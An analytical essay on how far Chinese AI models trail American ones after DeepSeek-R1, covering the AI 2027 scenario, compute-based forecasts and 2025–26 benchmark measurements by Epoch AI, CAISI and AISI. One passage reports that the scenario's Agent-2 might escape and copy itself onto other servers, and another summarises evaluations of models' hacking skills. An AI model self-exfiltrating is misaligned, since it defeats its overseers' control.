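Heim gave no figure. He and Pilz wrote that China had seemed far behind only months earlier and that DeepSeek had shattered that perception. But he and Huang warned that US companies kept their best work private, so public tests could make the American lead look smaller than it was.

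In a report published on 7 March, Allen wrote that the gap had "narrowed significantly" and that it was unrealistic to expect the United States to stay more than a year or two ahead, "even with extremely aggressive export controls". That limit is hard to reconcile with the growing advantage that Aschenbrenner had expected from secrecy. Allen still expected American companies to reach human-level AI first, and he thought export controls were a large part of the reason they were ahead at all.

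## Scenarios written after DeepSeek-R1

Someone writing a scenario, a dated story about how AI might develop, has to decide how many months behind a Chinese company is on a given date, such as August 2027, while a policy analyst can write that the American lead has narrowed without saying by how much. Several groups made such choices, or advised governments on them, in early 2025, within months of R1's release. Some used R1 as evidence, while others argued from older premises.

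### How far behind *AI 2027* put China

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025, ten weeks after R1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project to produce it, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped to write it. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes drastically faster. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly everything, arrives around the end of 2027. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

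AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. A footnote to that figure discusses R1, which followed o1 by little more than a month. It suggests that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and presumably had something as good as R1 a few months before o1's launch. In fact, o1-preview was already public by then, and counting from its release gives a gap of 4.3 months on some benchmarks, fairly close to the scenario's six.

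*AI 2027* cites R1 in support of its estimate of a six-month US lead, but this doesn't show that R1 changed the estimate. The team had started work the previous summer, and the footnote gives no earlier figure. Six months was still much shorter than the lead of years that Toner and colleagues had described in 2023.

AI 2027 predicted that frontier models would become far more expensive to develop. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-0, its public model at the end of 2025, with 10²⁷ operations, more than 300 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. By then it has spent $100 billion on data centres and is preparing to train models ten times larger again. According to another footnote, the price customers pay for a given level of ability was falling about 50-fold a year, a rate taken from Epoch AI. That figure covers the cost of running models, and AI 2027 gives no estimate of the cost of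 training a model to match an older one.

In the scenario, China keeps up by merging its companies' efforts and by theft. Its government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model OpenBrain has not released. They copy the file, about 2.5 terabytes, in 25 pieces from different servers in less than two hours. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain.

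That looks like China catching up, but the two months are not comparable with the earlier six. The scenario's explanatory boxes, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, define an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. Multiplying DeepCent's lag by OpenBrain's multiplier over the same period gives the gap in ordinary research time:

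| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | Lag in ordinary research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | about 1.5 | about 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10, rising to 25 | 20–50 months |
| November 2027 | 3 months | 25, rising to at least 50 | at least 75 months |

The backward-looking lag halves between 2026 and late 2027, while the gap in methods grows at least eightfold, which is why OpenBrain's leaders treat a two-month lead as possibly decisive. Methods account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario, and computing power accounts for the rest. Anyone who applies the "three to six months" from *AI 2027* to a world where research moves at its normal speed is assuming a much smaller gap than the one in the scenario.

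### The argument from computing power

Many readers thought the authors had underestimated China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answered them "In a word: compute", which is the field's term for computing power. The authors summarised their forecast as a Chinese lag of three to six months through 2028, although the scenario itself has DeepCent two months behind for part of 2027. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

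1. In 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%.
2. These shares will stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls made their computing around 60% more expensive.
3. America's chips belong to many competing companies. Google had about 15% of the world's computing power and OpenAI had 5–10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%.
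4. From 2026 China gathers most of its chips into a single project with 10% of the world total. The leading American company grows to 15–20%.
5. Neither side gets far ahead in methods, because they leak. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and rivals can learn a lot by talking to a model.
6. The American leader therefore has one and a half to two times as much computing power as the Chinese project, and keeps a modest lead.

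The first step has good support. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 large AI systems, also put the American share of total performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The fifth step contradicts Aschenbrenner's prediction that secrecy would widen the gaps between companies and between countries, and it fits R1 much better than his prediction does.

The merger in the fourth step is mostly a guess about Chinese politics, but it favours China, because separate Chinese companies would each have far fewer chips than the American leader.

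AI Futures Project did not show how an advantage in computing power turns into a number of months. A supplement to the scenario makes it possible to check. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year. If both sides use equally good methods and only computing power matters, a follower is behind by the time the leader took to grow from the follower's size to its own:

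lag in months = 12 × ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(3.4)

A ratio of 1.5 gives a lag of four months, and a ratio of 2 gives nearly seven. These figures are close to the paper's range, so its lag is about what its chip shares imply.

The same formula overestimates R1's lag. With DeepSeek at 1% of the world's computing power and OpenAI at 5–10%, it gives a lag of 16 to 23 months. The actual lag was about four months, at least in mathematics and programming. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* makes a similar objection, calling the focus on computing power myopic. Gyges wrote that if computing power were always the main factor, DeepSeek would not be prominent and Meta's Llama 4 would be a fantastic model.

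There are a few ways to defend the forecast. OpenAI did not use all its chips on o1, and R1 was weaker than o1 on factual knowledge. Most importantly, the early gains that reinforcement learning produced with little compute may not last, in which case chips would matter more in 2027 than they did in January 2025. But if followers can regularly make up for a fivefold shortage of chips, a Chinese project with half the leader's computing power should be much less than three months behind, and might even be ahead.

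The authors also dismissed China's potential advantage in talent too quickly. They supposed that China might eventually have two to four times as many good researchers as the United States. In their model of the intelligence explosion, however, having 1,000 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because they all need chips for their experiments. They wrote that China's advantage "barely even registers" compared with such numbers.

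If research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times as many researchers implies a power of about 0.47. Two to four times as many would then work 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, which would matter when the forecast lead is a few months. The thousandfold case also assumes that every AI researcher is as good as the best humans, so the effect of numbers alone would be somewhat smaller. The authors argue more convincingly that China may have no such advantage, because America recruits from all over the world.

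### A lead with an expiry date

AI Futures Project thought the length of the American advantage would depend partly on how strictly the United States enforced its export controls. Huawei could design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced wafers. Its Chinese supplier, SMIC, was far behind TSMC and could not buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the United States kept enforcing its controls badly, AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s.

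Enforcement could therefore determine whether the lead is slight and fades to almost nothing by 2030, or is strong and lasts beyond 2035. The authors thought a few hundred million dollars would pay for it and were astonished that the government was not spending the money. They also said they would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on an international framework.

The AI 2027 team conceded that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario was faster than the team's median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 during the project, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as what might happen if AI developed faster than in about 80% of cases. Some members'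 medians were therefore close to the period in which they expected the American advantage to run out.

### The "$1.6 billion" model

*Why America Wins* also misstates the cost of R1. It calls R1's performance for its price remarkable, but says that early reports of a $6 million budget were wrong and that "the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion". The $1.6 billion is the SemiAnalysis estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers, and the $6 million is the price of a single training run. By the same accounting, OpenBrain's model of late 2025 would have cost $100 billion, the amount the fictional company has spent on its data centres.

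The paper also says that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the sanctions took hold, and that such successes would therefore become rarer. This is only partly right, because DeepSeek bought its H800s after the first controls were introduced but before they were tightened in October 2023.

The mistake does not affect the forecast of a three-to-six-month lag, which is based on shares of the world's chips, but it does matter for replication cost. If matching a frontier model took $1.6 billion, very few organisations outside the largest technology companies and governments could do it. Many more could if it took tens of millions of dollars, a more reasonable budget for a newcomer repeating DeepSeek's work. The higher figure therefore makes a scenario with only two serious contenders easier to believe.

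### The missing open models

Andrew Dickson criticized this narrow cast in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*. Dickson thought scenario writers could reasonably predict that open models would disappear or fall behind, as long as they explained why. Instead, the writers mostly ignored open models, even though DeepSeek and Meta were releasing powerful ones and OpenAI was planning to.

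*AI 2027* does mention an open model, so Dickson overstated the case by writing that it mentions none. In the scenario, several public models match Agent-0 in early 2026, "including an open-weights model", which puts an open model only a few months behind the best public one. OpenBrain then releases Agent-1, a better model it had finished training the year before, and open models play no further part in the main story.

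*AI 2027* assumes that the leading companies will stay one to two years ahead of the best open models, which Scott Alexander said was already true in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. This was a rather long estimate even then, since Epoch AI put the gap at about one year. The scenario's intelligence explosion also takes only a year or two, so when the leading models pass the human level, open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. Alexander added that once AI became good at hacking, governments would press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to hold back their releases.

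Dickson's objection was mainly about the danger of open models. Nobody can force users to keep an open model's safeguards, and some users will have far worse intentions than OpenBrain's managers. In one branch of the scenario, a model from February 2028 can plan the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, Dickson argued, almost anyone could get such a plan by February 2029. Slowing frontier development could make this worse, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligence able to protect it.

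Kokotajlo replied in the comments that open models would not be good enough before 2028 to build a terrible virus on their own, and that few groups wanted to build one. He would worry much more if someone could show that, say, ten groups wanted to and lacked only the expertise an AI could supply. Perhaps "some minor lab somewhere" would release an open equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but by then large numbers of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the armed forces. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably catch any terrorists who tried to use the open model, and they would know how to limit the damage from any attack they failed to prevent. A year's lag during an intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo wrote, "is so long that it means irrelevance". He said more than once that he was not confident about this.

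The February 2027 model is Agent-2, which Chinese spies work hard to steal. It is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that it might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers. Kokotajlo replied that a similar model could be released as a free download a year later without making much difference.

That follows if progress is as fast as the scenario supposes. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 in February 2027, 4 from March, 10 from June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each value holds until the next, the company does about 110 months of ordinary research in those eight months. An open model one year behind is then more than nine years behind in methods, not counting progress after September. At OpenBrain's early 2026 multiplier of 1.5, the model would be only a year and a half behind, compared with one year if there were no acceleration.

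The authors themselves were very unsure about the speed. During 2027 their AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task, and they thought this might plausibly take up to five times as long. In that case an open model a year behind the leader would have missed only about a fifth of the transition. It would still be a serious competitor, or a serious weapon. When Dickson asked for evidence that a year's lag meant irrelevance, Kokotajlo answered, "I think it depends on takeoff speeds?" and pointed to the scenario's own research. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence.)

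Speed is not quite enough either, because the owner of the superintelligence must also use it for defence before anyone causes a disaster with a weaker model. The reply deals reasonably well with 2028, but for the two years before that it relies on a guess about how few people want to build a virus. Kokotajlo's main excuse was lack of space, and he invited Dickson to write a counter-scenario. Dickson later made the same complaint in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* about an essay by Amodei that runs to nearly 20,000 words and never mentions open models.

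### Rhodium Group's five assumptions

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* is the clearest case of a revision that cites R1. The research firm wrote it in early 2025, after American policy had gone, in its words, from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" in the week between the AI Diffusion Rule and R1. Rhodium Group listed five assumptions behind American policy and examined what could break each of them:

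| Assumption in US policy | What could break it, according to Rhodium Group |
|---|---|
| Chip controls will hold back Chinese chipmaking and widen the US lead in hardware | Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories |
| Chinese AI can largely be confined to China | Developers abroad were quickly adopting DeepSeek's open model |
| Other countries will depend on American chips, software and cloud services | Governments can adapt an open model to their own language and economy, and resent limits on chips |
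| US companies can protect their investment in frontier models | o1's advantage was short-lived, and R1 undercut its price |
| AI will need a huge and rapid increase in power supply | Very large training centres may not pay if followers keep catching up quickly |

R1 weakens the second and fourth assumptions most. A Chinese company needs chips to sell AI computing abroad, and China was struggling to make them. But the company can spread an open model just by publishing the weights, which customers can run on American chips. The Diffusion Rule could not stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights of its own model.

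The fourth assumption concerns the leader's ability to recover its development spending. Rhodium Group reported estimates that OpenAI earned a margin of 50–75% on access to its models but lost $5 billion in 2024, on revenue of $3.7 billion, because it spent so much on developing them. If a follower can offer a similar model a few months later at 4% of the price, the leader has very little time to recover that spending.

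Rhodium Group revised only part of its outlook. It wrote that DeepSeek's methods "do not invalidate the case for large-scale AI compute", because American companies would adopt them and build bigger models. It did not estimate the US lead in months. Officials at the Commerce Department expected the lead to grow as American data centres installed Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which China could not buy. Rhodium Group called this the first major test of their theory and said the hardware lead was still an open question.

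Rhodium Group also explained why openness might suit a country that is short of chips. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns less than its rivals if everyone keeps their methods secret, but it benefits from their experiments if they publish. The firm therefore expected the Chinese government to go on tolerating open releases, even though American companies could use them too. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China starts moving its AI work into a single secure state project in 2026.

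### Sabotage, resilience and time to adapt

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no country could safely use a lead in AI to dominate the rest, but did not estimate the size of the American lead. In their view, a state that tried to build superintelligence would invite sabotage from its rivals, by cyberattack or even by the bombing of its data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors.

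Deterrence of this kind depends on frontier AI staying expensive, because a rival can find and attack a data centre worth billions of dollars much more easily than a few rented servers. Cheap replication would weaken deterrence, and open release would undermine the attempt to keep capabilities from terrorists. R1 is evidence on both points, but the argument for deterrence is based on how easily states can sabotage each other, not on R1. R1 also cannot explain the change in Schmidt's view of China, which had already happened in November 2024.

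A commenter on Dickson's essay argued that if dangerous AI requires a $30 billion training run, governments could in theory find and stop anyone attempting one. They have much less chance of stopping a researcher with $4,500, roughly the computing bill for the reasoning model DeepScaleR. The comparison is a little unfair, since DeepScaleR was a small model that was good only at mathematics and was built on a model that others had paid to train. But open release weakens control precisely because it lets researchers build on expensive work that is already public.

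In April, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. On this view, a lead of a few months in models matters little. They thought it impractical to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers, since the knowledge was already widespread and better methods and cheaper hardware kept lowering the cost of building it. They preferred resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology. R1 is a good example of falling costs and spreading knowledge, but both trends were well established before its release.

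A later essay in the same series, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and the limits were somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is a large stock of advanced chips. Chips are a real bottleneck for training a frontier model from scratch, as *Why America Wins* assumes, but much less of one for running a model that another company has released.

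Helen Toner, who had co-written the 2023 article on China's weakness in AI, took a position between control and resilience that spring. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposed making better use of "adaptation buffers". *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, explains the term as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible, which society can use to prepare. If a frontier model finds faults in hospital software, for example, hospitals have until that capability is widely accessible to repair them.

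The length of a buffer depends on both the cost of replication and how soon a comparable open model is released. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and a criminal group can afford $1 million. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the group could train its own in about five years. But if a company releases an equally capable open model after one year, the buffer ends then. In this example, the lag of open models matters more than the cost of training. For the skills on which R1 matched o1-preview, the buffer lasted a little over four months.

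A buffer that short makes Toner's proposal harder to carry out. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made much the same case for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* in May 2024, eight months before R1. They argued that controlling which AI systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. With R1, DeepSeek joined those developers and made its model available to everyone.

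## Measuring the gap between Chinese and US models, 2025 to mid-2026

People who wrote scenarios in early 2025 mostly had to guess how far China was behind the US. By mid-2026, several organisations had measured the gap. Epoch AI tracked it with its index of general capability, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests for the US and British governments, and Stanford University compared ratings on a public leaderboard. Their estimates ranged from almost no gap to about eight months. The organisations looked at different models and skills and used different rules for converting test scores into months.

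### From test scores to months

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow a gap for several years. Models improve so fast that a test that separates them one year may be too easy the next, and nobody runs every model on every test. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

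*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task that matches its ability, an 88% chance if the task is two units easier, and a 12% chance if it is two units harder. Software fits the abilities and difficulties to the whole table of successes and failures. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both tests.

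CAISI then converts ability into points, like chess ratings. It equates 200 points with three times the odds of solving a task, which is the usual chess scale, rounded (400 points mean tenfold odds). DeepSeek V4 Pro, the flagship model DeepSeek released in late April 2026, scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving any given task:

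| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same difference in ability is obvious on a hard test and nearly invisible on an easy one.

CAISI measures the gap in months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and finding how much earlier the American ones reached a given score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so it was about eight months behind. It was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 but only 199 behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a month later, the gap in points would have looked much smaller at V4 Pro's launch. The gap in months would have been about the same, because it depends mostly on when American models reached V4 Pro's level.

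The method used to measure the delay matters most when the leader improves in large steps. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In a separate analysis, it gives 136.6 to o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and 142.7 to the version of o1 released on 17 December. R1 was 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini's release and five weeks behind counting from o1's, the same delays as on the individual benchmarks. A straight line drawn between the two American models gives about three months. All three estimates are valid, but Epoch AI's statement that Chinese models have never been less than four months behind fits only the count from o1-mini, the last American leader that R1 matched.

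### Epoch AI's index

CAISI runs its own tests and fits its formula to individual tasks, while Epoch AI mostly uses overall benchmark scores, including many published by others. Epoch's formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is σ(*α_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, concedes that no single number can really capture what a model can do, but defends the simplest version on the grounds that its results are consistent with expert opinion.

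Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. To measure the gap on each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

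Epoch AI has also compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025, it estimated that open models were three months behind on average, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated the gap since January at four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

The four-month figure comes from a generous rule. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, even though it was probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The eight-point gap supports the longer figure. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equals nearly seven months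 of progress.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the October average covers nearly three years and the May average covers five months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models were about a year behind, but this doesn't show that the gap then shrank to a quarter of its size, because the three-month average includes 2023 and 2024. Most of the difference between those two figures must come from the method.

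### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some private. It did not estimate the gap in months. The best American model scored higher on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

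In December, CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The scores, in percent, include the original R1:

| Test | R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
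| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on the mathematics competition but solved little more than half as many of the cybersecurity tasks as GPT-5 did. Anyone who tested only one of these skills could have reported that China had caught up or that it was far behind, depending on which skill they tested.

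DeepSeek had originally reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, almost twice the score in CAISI's table. On the science questions, DeepSeek's 71.5% was close to CAISI's 72.6%. A model must read files, run programs and try again to repair software, whereas a science question needs only an answer. Its software score therefore depends heavily on the tools and the number of tokens the tester allows. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' for such reasons. Scores from different testers are thus hard to compare on tasks of this kind, and CAISI's lower figure does not prove that DeepSeek exaggerated.

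### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek released it under the same permissive licence as R1. DeepSeek's technical report, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, says that V4 Pro trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that the model feels further behind than that.

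CAISI published its estimate of about eight months on 1 May 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, CAISI noted, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. On CAISI's nine tests, two of which were not public, it looked more like GPT-5. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas of skill, and to each test within an area, which gives the shares below. The three mathematics competitions appear as one average:

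| Test | Share of the weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
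| GPQA Diamond | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics competitions | 20% | 96% | 94% | 98% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that the large difference in points came from the cybersecurity test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cybersecurity test and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI calculated ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the public leaderboard.

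The table supports them. The three disputed tests account for half the weight, and V4 Pro is 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on each. On the other six, counting the mathematics competitions separately, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four and narrowly loses on GPQA. Without the disputed tests, V4 Pro would look level with a model less than three months old.

CAISI reports that it committed to its set of tests in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it had set the model up properly. Neither step settles how much each test should count, and a single set of abstract puzzles can still get a fifth of the weight.

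A better argument for keeping the disputed tests is that they are harder and provide most of the information about which model is ahead. All three models score at least 90% on GPQA and the three mathematics competitions, so those tests can barely separate them. The peculiarities Brand and Lambert found are a reason to put a wide margin of error around the eight-month estimate. That margin should be wider than the one implied by CAISI's 28 points either way for V4 Pro's score, which does not account for the choice of tests.

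Brand and Lambert also criticised CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models with simple tools and a fixed budget of tokens. AI developers train their models to work inside programs such as Claude Code, which manage long tasks for the models. According to CAISI's results, no model could reliably translate software from one programming language to another, yet developers had just used AI to do this for Bun, a large project, by changing a million lines of code. Tests with simple tools probably underestimate what models can do, but that applies to American models too, and Brand and Lambert do not show that V4 Pro would gain more from better tools. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are close to closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

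The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. It noted that an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. Lutnick's remarks in September make the suspicion understandable. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is only one month more than the average gap Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models, so a political motive isn't needed to explain it.

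In September 2025, CAISI reported that an American model could do similar work to DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less. But in May 2026, it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Cybersecurity

AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed, which is more worrying for anyone relying on it as time to prepare. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had used other organisations' data to put open models four to eight months behind in general. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used its own measurements to put recent open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

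AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and another American model from four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stops because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step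 or because it loses track of a long plan.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark took the difference between the two tests as a sign that open models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI found a similar pattern. He also placed V4 Pro's result on the separate tasks between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight months rather than five.

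The gap probably narrowed from 2025 to 2026, but the evidence comes from two models and from earlier tests that AISI did not publish in detail. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from February, before those jumps, and AISI warned that its results do not predict how long open models will take to match them.

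Price also matters, because an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack using the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

### Leaderboard ratings

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in mid-April, gave the smallest estimate of the gap. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that China had "nearly closed" it. Stanford used ratings from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. In February 2025, R1 was rated 1,400 and o1 was rated 1,405. In March 2026, the best American model, Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464.

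Stanford describes these gaps as 0.4% and 2.7%, but the percentages mean very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would turn 2.7% into 1.6% without changing any votes. Converting the gaps into expected vote shares is more useful. On the usual scale, ignoring ties, a five-point lead means winning 50.7% of the votes, and a 39-point lead means winning 55.6%. Voters' preference for the American model therefore grew from negligible to slight but clear.

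A model with a small lead in Arena votes can have a large lead in ability. Most people who vote on Arena cannot set a task that takes an expert 20 hours, and both models may answer an everyday request well. Stanford also cites research suggesting that companies can improve their ratings by adapting models to the platform. Arena ratings are good evidence that ordinary chatbot users would lose little by choosing a Chinese model, but they don't reliably show who leads in hacking or software engineering.

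### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Published | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | April 2026 | Chinese and US models, users' votes | 39 rating points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
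| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI's three-month and seven-month estimates measure different gaps, one for open models and the other for Chinese models. In 2023 and much of 2024, the best open models were usually American, and almost always Meta's Llamas, according to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). China was much further behind than open models were. By early 2026, all the open models discussed as rivals to the frontier were Chinese, so the two comparisons had become much more alike. They still differ because some Chinese models are closed, and in Stanford's data the best Chinese model was ten points ahead of the best open one.

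The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public or private. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks or accidentally include the questions in training data. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, which is one reason it gives that its own estimate of the gap may be too low. V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's. Private testing doesn't explain all of that difference, because CAISI's cybersecurity test draws on a public collection of problems.

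The gap also varies by skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating it as a single distance hides which capabilities people are comparing. Chinese models were roughly level with American ones in mathematics by late 2025. The gap was widest on long tasks that a model has to carry out on its own.

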